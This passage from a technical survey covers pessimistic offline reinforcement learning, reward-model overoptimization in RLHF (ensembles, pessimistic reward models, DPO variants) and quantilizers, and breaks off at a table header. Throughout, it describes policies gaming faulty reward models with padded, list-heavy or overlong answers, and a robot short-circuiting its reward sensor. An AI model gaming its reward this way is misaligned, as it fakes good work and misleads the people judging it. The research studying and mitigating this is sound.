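Li and colleagues explain the mechanism with a five-by-five grid world. The agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The log contains 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route that ends in lava. An episode ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps run out.

An imitator copies the most common route and walks into the lava, for a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, goes to the key and gets 0.92, the highest possible return, whether the rewards are true, zero, random or negated.

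Suppose all the rewards are 0. The log contains nothing after the agent touches lava, so the algorithm gives that state its lowest allowed value, which Li and colleagues set below any return the agent could get. If we ignore the penalty for rarely tried actions, that value is −1, while lasting all 20 steps is worth 0. The only logged route that lasts 20 steps leads to the key, so the agent takes it because the log continues there, without having learned anything about lava or keys.

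The very low value is essential. In Jin and colleagues' original version, no value can drop below 0, so every action would tie if all rewards were zero.

More generally, a sufficiently pessimistic agent behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c}(\pi)\le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the logged reward, whether or not it is correct, and the cost $c$ is 1 when the agent takes an action that the log never shows in that state, and 0 otherwise. The constraint therefore requires the agent never to leave the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, though the agent needs no drive to preserve itself.

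Unlike imitation, the constraint requires an agent to consider where its actions eventually lead. Each step toward the lava is an ordinary logged action, so only an agent that plans ahead can detect that the path leads outside the data. This is also why the falls had to be removed from the dataset. A logged fall marks the end of an episode, and an algorithm could treat a robot lying on the ground as still within the data.

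### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues proved that such an agent does well on the true reward under two main conditions, along with some technical ones:

1. The algorithm is pessimistic enough. Its policy must do nearly as well as any policy the data cover, under every reward function that matches the log's labels on logged actions and goes as low as $-R$ elsewhere. $R$ must be large enough that leaving the data doesn't pay.
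2. The data are positively biased. Every policy that solves the constrained problem, with any of the wrong rewards under consideration, must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's true value. Policies that nearly solve it may fall short by slightly more.

The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon+O(\iota)$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\iota$ shrinks toward zero as the pessimism and the dataset grow. The chance that the agent leaves the data, with later steps counting for less, is at most $\iota$.

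A pessimistic agent is normally safe because its uncertainty set contains the truth. Here, every reward function in the set matches the wrong labels on the logged actions, so the set usually excludes the true reward. The agent is cautious only about what is missing from the log and fully trusts the labels in it. The guarantee therefore holds only if the data compensate for the wrong labels, and assuming positive bias comes close to assuming this.

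The condition is still useful because common ways of collecting data can produce it. If the log comes from a single optimal deterministic policy, an agent can stay inside the data only by copying that policy. If collectors stop a run whenever it starts to go badly, long runs will be good runs even when the policy that produced them is poor. The condition fails if an expert occasionally tries terrible actions, because the log then covers those actions too. An imitator might still do well with that data.

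Li and colleagues created some of the bias in Meta-World. They ended each run when it succeeded and counted it as staying at the goal forever, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps. In the original version, all runs last 500 steps and the data generally have no positive bias.

### More varied data, more dependence on the reward

Collecting data that are as varied as possible, which is the usual advice, can lower an agent's score when its reward is wrong. For ATAC on the hopper, moving from the medium log to the more varied replay log raised the score with the true reward from 84.8 to 101.5, but lowered the score with the negated reward from 91.5 to 48.1. Varied data contain more ways to survive, and which one the agent learns depends on the reward.

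On the replay log with the negated reward, PSPI's hopper stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0, about what a hopper earns by standing still. It satisfied the constraint but avoided moving forward, which the negated reward penalized.

The half-cheetah gives a cleaner comparison because its mixed log adds medium runs to expert ones. With negated rewards, ATAC scored 93.1 when trained on the expert log and 41.0 when trained on the mixture, close to the medium data's average of 40.7. A designer who trusts the reward should therefore want broad data, but a narrow log of good behavior may be better if the reward could be wrong.

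### Deleting the unsafe data

If pessimistic agents stick to the behavior in their data, a designer might make them safe by deleting the unsafe behavior. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which simulated robots push boxes, press buttons, reach goals or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. They deleted every step with a safety cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI on the remaining data with the true reward.

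ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task, which had the full data and the cost limit, did so on 7. ATAC's result is good for such a crude method, but on the four circle tasks its costs were 2.8 to 6.0 times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets are hard, since other algorithms struggled too, but a specialized algorithm did stay within the limit on one of them.

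Later work suggests that the choice of what to delete matters a great deal. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, compared imitators on 15 similar tasks. Imitators of whole runs that stayed within the cost limit were safe on 12 tasks, but imitators of safe segments were safe on only 2. Avoiding a hazard takes several coordinated steps, and cutting runs into segments can separate those steps. The result may not fully carry over to pessimistic agents, which look ahead in a way that imitators don't. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also removes whole unsafe runs before training.

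Haroon and Fleming also found that selecting training data can work where lowering an algorithm's cost target fails. One specialist algorithm broke the cost limit on eight tasks even when they set its target at a fifth of the limit, but it became safe when they trained it on a certified selection of runs. Their certification uses yes-or-no safety labels on 200 runs and has at most a 10% chance of approving a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe. It covers only the training data and does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe.

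Deleting data can also make an agent less safe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a method that learns partly from comparisons between short clips of behavior. The method failed to learn safe behavior when it was trained without the comparisons in which the preferred clip or both clips were unsafe.

Ordinary driving logs almost always end safely, much like a log with the accidents deleted. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two models that predict what a car's camera will see next, using footage from just before real crashes. The models often predicted that no crash would happen, filling the gap in their data with the safe endings they had seen. Safe-only data therefore protect an agent only if it is pessimistic and avoids what the data don't cover.

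### Good behavior without a good objective

Li and colleagues describe offline learning as "doubly robust", meaning that it works if either the reward is correct and the log covers the best policy, or the data are positively biased. This could help where people can't write down a good reward, or where collecting bad examples would be unethical. For example, a medical agent might learn to avoid harming patients without a log of harmed patients.

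But this robustness also makes good behavior weak evidence of a good reward. A team could train an agent on a faulty reward, watch it perform well, and conclude that the reward was fine. The fault might appear only when the team added more varied data.

Researchers who study how to learn rewards from human preferences have run into this problem. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work in their field used D4RL, where completely wrong rewards can produce good policies. They built new datasets to avoid this, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted them because agents trained on random or constant rewards perform poorly there. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler check,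 which is to also train an agent on each task with every reward set to zero. If that agent does as well as one trained on the true reward, the task can't be used to judge whether a learned reward is good.

Bias in the data can also lead a pessimistic agent to act against the designer's wishes. Suppose a hospital's doctors rarely offered an effective treatment to one group of patients, and never offered it to the sickest of them. Even if an analyst relabeled every record with a perfect measure of health, a pessimistic agent would still avoid the treatment for the sickest patients in that group, because no record shows how it would affect them. Li and colleagues warn that offline agents can pick up social biases this way, and that new reward labels cannot easily remove them.

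## Penalizing uncertain reward models in language-model training

The offline agents given wrong rewards were trained as if the labels in their logs were correct. Developers of language models have more reason to doubt the reward. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions are unreliable for answers unlike the ones people have judged.

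### From human comparisons to a reward

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a base policy, a language model that has learned to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ that explains these choices:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

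If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time.

Finally, the developers train the language model to score well without moving too far from the base policy $\pi_0$. They maximize the average score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$, a measure of how far the new policy has moved. The solution multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score:

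$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws $n$ answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose the base policy gives an ordinary answer worth 0 on 89.9% of tries, a good answer worth 1 on 10%, and a long, padded answer worth −1 on 0.1%. The reward model scores ordinary and good answers correctly but gives padded ones a 3. The formula then gives:

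| $\lambda$ | Share of padded answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 2.92 | −0.93 |

Mild training doubles the true value. Stronger training raises the score further but makes the answers worse, a failure called overoptimization. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved that the harm from training on a faulty reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward error and with $1/\lambda$. In the example, one rare kind of answer with a score 4 points too high is enough to ruin the policy.

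### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

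Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gold score, measured from the base policy's own, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so a policy with four times the KL divergence of the best one has a gold score no better than the initial policy's. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed it up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

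The mildest form of the optimizer's curse can't fully explain the downturn. If a proxy's errors were independent noise from one bell curve, and true values also followed a bell curve, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, just by less than their scores suggested. The gold score can fall only if some errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, as with the padded answers above.

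Gao and colleagues also tried different KL penalties and found that the penalties acted like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, a penalty did not improve the gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their scaling law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

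### Averages, minimums and penalties for disagreement

A single reward model gives a score but no margin of error. One way to get a margin is to train several models, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ in three ways:

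- **Mean:** $\frac1k\sum_i r_i$
- **Minimum:** $\min_i r_i$
- **Variance penalty:** the mean minus $c$ times the variance of the scores

The mean is not pessimistic, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can pull the average up. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. Human raters often disagree, so in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat the average single model, raising the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimization, but the gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty.

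The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Using the minimum score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but stopping it completely also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy toward answers on which the models disagreed.

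Taking the minimum score can also mislead if each reward model has its own arbitrary zero. People compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of a model's scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions about which answer they prefer. The lowest score may therefore come from the model with the lowest zero, regardless of the answer's quality. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

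### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from a single worst-case problem. Let $p$ be the distribution of scores for one answer, for example with equal weight on each model in an ensemble. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the average score as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from $p$:

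$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

To solve it, define $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and the tilted distribution $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts weight toward low scores. Substituting $Q^*$ into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The pessimistic score is therefore

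$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose ten reward models judge an answer, and eight score it 1 while two score it −1. The mean is 0.60. At $\beta=1$ the formula gives $-\log(0.8e^{-1}+0.2e)\approx0.18$. The table adds other values of $\beta$ and compares the formula with the variance penalty, whose multiple $c$ corresponds to $1/(2\beta)$:

| $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Formula | Variance penalty |
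|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −0.84 | −2.60 |
| Near 0 | 100% | −1 | Falls without limit |

When the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is very large, the adversary barely changes the distribution, so the result is close to the mean score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. At $\beta=0.25$, the adversary moves nearly all the weight to the two low scores, which brings the average to about −1. The penalty for this change adds $0.25\times\log5\approx0.40$, so the total is −0.60.

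The variance penalty matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a bell curve. These scores form two clumps, and below $\beta=0.2$ the penalty gives the answer a lower score than any of the ten models did. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, which are too small to estimate much about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

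Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same number for $\beta$ and for the weight $\lambda$ of the KL penalty on the policy, which avoids tuning a separate setting. But the two limit different things, and a designer may want them to differ. They also show that a standard Bayesian treatment gives the same formula with the signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. In the example with $\beta=1$ it gives 0.81, so uncertainty raises the score.

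The adversary can only reweight scores that the ensemble contains. If all ten models score an answer 1, the formula gives 1 for every $\beta$, even if the answer is terrible.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues found that this happens with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

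This variety made ensembles useful. On a summarization task, summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model beat the base policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% with one whose members had different pretraining. Taking the minimum of the members' scores generally did worse than the other ways of combining them, and taking the mean was usually best or close to it.

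But reinforcement learning found weaknesses that the models had in common:

- In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, whether people had preferred them or not. After training on an ensemble, about 50% did.
- On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original also doubled. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing like this long.
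- Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and stripped out numbers. A summary that asserts very little is hard to fault.

Eisenstein and colleagues used the mean for these tests, so they did not directly test a penalty for disagreement. Policies trained on each member alone drifted the same way on length and numbers, which suggests that using the minimum would have helped little with either. It might have helped more with lists, which became that common for only three of the five members.

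The score that model $i$ gives an answer can be split into three parts:

$$r_i=r_{\text{true}}+b+e_i$$

The error shared by all the models is $b$, and the error specific to model $i$ is $e_i$. The variance of the scores depends only on the $e_i$, so a penalty based on it cannot detect $b$. Taking the minimum score offsets $b$ only if some $e_i$ lowers the score by at least as much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that training on a large ensemble approaches training on the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero, but any error the models share remains.

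Shared errors are likely because the models learn from the same comparisons. If people slightly prefer longer summaries, every model can learn that length is good. The data doesn't show where this stops being true, so the models extrapolate in the same direction and may all give a high score to a summary five times too long. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimization takes the policy.

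The trained policy games the penalty by producing answers on which the reward models agree, but their agreement no longer means that the answers are good.

Reward models can also disagree when their average score is right. Five models may give very different scores to an unusual but excellent answer, and a penalty for disagreement would then steer the policy toward more familiar answers. The size of the penalty measures how much the models' training left the score undetermined, which is related to their error but can be much larger or smaller.

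The choice of judge may explain why Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results. They measured quality by the gold model's scores, so if that model rewarded padding as much as the proxies did, padding would have counted as an improvement.

### Looking for the harshest plausible reward model

Five trained models are a tiny sample of the reward models that would fit the comparisons. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search the whole class for a harsh one. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

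1. It finds the policy that looks good under the current reward model, by best-of-64 sampling from the base policy.
2. It adjusts the reward model to lower that policy's score relative to a reference policy, while still predicting people's choices well.

If the comparisons don't establish whether padded answers are good, PET can move toward a reward model that gives them lower scores, even if no ordinary training run would have produced that model. If people's choices favored padding, that model would fit the data worse, and PET could not move as far toward it.

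Xu and colleagues tested whether the result was safe to optimize without a KL penalty. They trained a policy with 1 billion parameters to summarize posts, and another language model judged its summaries against ones written by people:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
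| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward did very badly, but training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result of the four. That last policy ended up very far from where it started, so a large KL divergence does not have to mean bad answers. It beat the usual method by only 0.6 points, so the experiment is better evidence that pessimism can replace the KL penalty than that it produces better summaries. The judge was also a language model, which could share some of the reward model's biases.

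Another approach directly penalizes answers for their distance from familiar ones. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each answer into a short internal description that keeps what matters for predicting preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in this compressed space. They penalize each answer by its distance in that space from the base policy's usual outputs, and prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism. Such a penalty can catch a strange answer even when every reward model scores it highly, provided the compression kept whatever makes the answer strange.

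### What the guarantees require

Several methods provably avoid overoptimization when the data cover a good policy, a condition that the guarantees for offline agents also require. Xu and colleagues show that the policy PET chooses does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy the comparisons cover. The shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They also assume that the true reward is among the reward models PET can represent (realizability).

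Other methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. The best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_0e^{r/\lambda}$, so its probabilities reveal the reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}$$

Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons. But DPO treats the implied reward as exact, and its guarantee holds only if the data cover every policy.

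In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic version that adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. For a single prompt, the coverage of a policy $\pi$ by the data is

$$C=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

and the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is exactly $C-1$. Penalizing it therefore penalizes poor coverage. It is much stricter than KL divergence about making rare answers common. In the example of padded answers, the policy trained at $\lambda=0.25$ has a KL divergence of about 6.5 from the base policy, but a chi-squared divergence of about 925.

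Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that the chi-squared guarantee assumes the base policy generated the answers that people compared. Developers often break this condition by training on answers from other companies' models, whose output probabilities they can't see.

Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, avoids the problem with an ensemble of policies. It splits the comparisons into parts and trains a policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. After a correction that puts the members on a common scale, the final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it. For example, if three members' corrected values for an answer are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, PEPO can draw the answer from the first member, keep it with probability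 $0.02/0.30$, or about 7%, and otherwise draw again.

If the members have little in common, this can take many draws. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could then reply that it does not know instead of falling back on its best guess.

The proof for PEPO requires coverage only of the policy that PEPO is compared with, but it treats every possible answer as a separate item. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. Ten-word answers from a vocabulary of 1,000 words give $10^{30}$ possibilities, so the bound is not useful for a language model.

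PEPO still did well in practice. Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on answers from a mixture of other models. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while PEPO with at least two or three members improved and then leveled off. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's best version beat the starting model on 76.1% of prompts, compared with 70.7% for the chi-squared method. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Adding more members eventually hurt the 7-billion-parameter models, because each member had less training data.

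Pessimism can also be applied later, when the model answers a prompt. InferenceTimePessimism, a 2025 method from Huang and colleagues, draws many candidate answers, 8,192 per prompt in their tests, and chooses among them cautiously. Xu and colleagues could run it with only 64, got a low win rate, and left the method out of their comparison because they thought the test was probably unfair to it.

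Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use ordinary statistics to make best-of-n sampling pessimistic. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, taken from inside an existing language model. They also estimate how reliable different groups of raters are. They then compute a confidence interval for each answer's reward and return the answer with the highest lower bound. The guarantee requires comparison data that cover the best answers, and the loss shrinks at the same rate as for PET.

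Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 805 prompts, with a separate reward model as judge:

| Candidates per prompt | Ordinary best-of-n | Pessimistic best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic rule scored higher at every size, and when Liu and colleagues also tried three other variants of best-of-n, pessimistic versions did better in 17 of 20 cases. But both rules' scores peaked at 40 candidates. By 128 candidates, the ordinary rule's score had fallen 50.5 points and the pessimistic rule's 50.1, which looks like overoptimization. The confidence interval accounts for having too few comparisons to estimate the weights precisely, but not for the possibility that no weighted sum of those features matches what people want. More comparisons wouldn't fix that kind of error.

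## Quantilizers: sampling from the best part of a trusted distribution

A penalty for uncertainty works only if there is some sign of where the reward is unreliable, and errors that all the reward models share give no such sign. A quantilizer works without one by limiting how far the agent can depart from a source of actions that rarely does serious harm, such as a careful person.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in 2015. It starts with a trusted distribution $\pi_0$, which gives the probability that the person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by their estimated utility $U$, keeps the best-ranked fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from that part:

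$$\pi_q(a)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cutoff}\\ \text{whatever probability is left} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cutoff}\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it}\end{cases}$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks a random action from the top 10% of what the person might do. A quantilizer with $q=1$ imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches 0, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action the person might take.

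The language model from the previous section shows the effect. Good answers, worth 1, made up 10% of its output, and padded ones, worth −1 but scored at 3, made up 0.1%. The rest were worth 0. With that model as the trusted distribution, quantilizing gives:

| $q$ | Padded | Good | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
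| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | −1.00 |

In this example, training with a KL penalty never raises the true value above about 0.25, whatever the penalty's weight, because padded answers score so high that they dominate the output before good answers become common. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of answers, so the percentages in the table would be the same if the reward model had scored padded answers at 3,000.

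### The bound on hidden costs

Let $c(a)\ge0$ be a cost of action $a$ that the estimated utility leaves out. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, so the expected cost rises by at most the same factor:

$$\pi_q(a)\le\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\quad\text{for every } a$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_a\pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

MIRI's *New paper*, a 2015 summary of Taylor's work, states that a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The bound doesn't require anyone to know what the harm is, and it holds even if an enemy wrote the utility function.

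Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of this is at most $n$ times the answer's original probability. The expected cost is therefore at most $n$ times the original, the same bound as for a quantilizer at $q=1/n$, but the average score is lower than the quantilizer's. In the example, best-of-10 averages 0.68 and the 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.02. The guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this by lowering the scores of uncertain answers, without changing the sampling.

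### Why this is pessimism

Suppose an agent knows only that hidden costs average at most $k$ under the trusted distribution. Its uncertainty set contains every cost function that fits this description. An adversary choosing from the set would put all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that action is $a^*$, the adversary can give it a cost of $k/\pi_0(a^*)$, which still averages $k$ under the trusted distribution. The worst-case expected cost of a policy $\pi$ is therefore

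$$\max_c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=k\,\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The ratio on the right is the coverage number $C^*$ from offline learning, with the trusted distribution in place of the log. If the agent might take an action that has zero probability under the trusted distribution, the ratio is infinite and the possible harm has no limit.

To keep the worst-case cost at or below $k/q$, the agent must not make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Within that limit, it gets the most estimated utility by giving the best-ranked action as much probability as it can, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is the quantilizer, and no other rule with the same bound on worst-case cost guarantees more estimated utility.

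The guaranteed value is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U]-k/q$, so a designer who knows $k$ can use it to choose $q$. In the example, the reward model overrates each padded answer by 4 points, so $k$ is 0.004. The guarantee is 0.98 at $q=0.1$ and 0.80 at $q=0.01$, and is highest when $q$ is just above 0.1. These figures match the true values in the table because the reward model's errors all fall on the top-ranked answer, where an adversary would put them. If the designer knew only that $k$ was at most 0.11, plain imitation would have the best guarantee, but that guarantee would be slightly below zero, so the agent would do better to give no answer.

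The proof also assumes that the utility function never leaves out anything good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when it does, with $k$ now limiting the average net harm under the trusted distribution:

- If hidden benefits have a known maximum, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, though a weaker one.
- If hidden harms have a known maximum but hidden benefits do not, either imitation or outright maximization gives the best guarantee.
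- If neither has a maximum, only imitation has any guarantee.

Suppose a doctor's habits include a slow checkup that occasionally saves a life and a shortcut that occasionally kills a patient, and the benefits and harms balance out. A quantilizer that ranks these habits by patients seen per hour would keep the shortcut and drop the checkup, so it would cause harm even though the doctor's habits were harmless on average.

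### Long tasks

Suppose each action a careful person takes has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000 per action. Over 1,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one catastrophe can reach

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{1000}\approx9.5\%$$

The person's chance over the same 1,000 actions is about 0.1%. Over 10,000 actions, the quantilizer's chance can reach 63%. To keep its chance below 1% over 1,000 actions, the designer would need to raise $q$ to about 0.1. A limit that is safe for one decision may therefore allow far too much risk over a long job.

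The problem is worse when harm takes several coordinated steps. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual actions in a row, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time. The person would take all five about once in 10 billion tries, but an agent that applies $q=0.01$ separately at each step could take all five with certainty if each ranked highest at its step.

The agent can avoid this by ranking complete plans and sampling once from the top 1%. The disastrous sequence would then have a chance of at most one in 100 million, but the agent would lose most of the benefit of optimizing. Suppose each of 1,000 steps contributes an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sampling from the top 1% at every step gains about 2,665 in total, while sampling from the top 1% of complete plans gains about 84, because good and bad steps mostly cancel out within a plan.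 Sampling whole plans also doesn't improve the bound for catastrophes that occur independently at each step. That bound is still 100 times 0.1%, or 10%.

Taylor recognized that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Limiting each step of a plan is enough if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each step, but a designer who fears harm from steps acting in combination has to limit the whole plan and accept a much smaller gain.

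### Early experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the robot the maximum reward.

Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. If at most a fraction $f$ of states are corrupt, the best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt f$, and the agent's average shortfall per step, or regret, is at most

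$$1-\big(1-\sqrt f\big)^2$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly all of the available reward. The proof assumes that the agent can stay in any state it chooses and that high rewards are common. At this threshold of about 0.97, at least 3% of states must have a true reward that high, so that corrupt states are a small minority of the candidates.

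They tested the agent in a grid of 25 tiles, with one, two or four goal tiles that gave a reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile appeared to give 1 but really gave 0, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. These are the average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.8$ |
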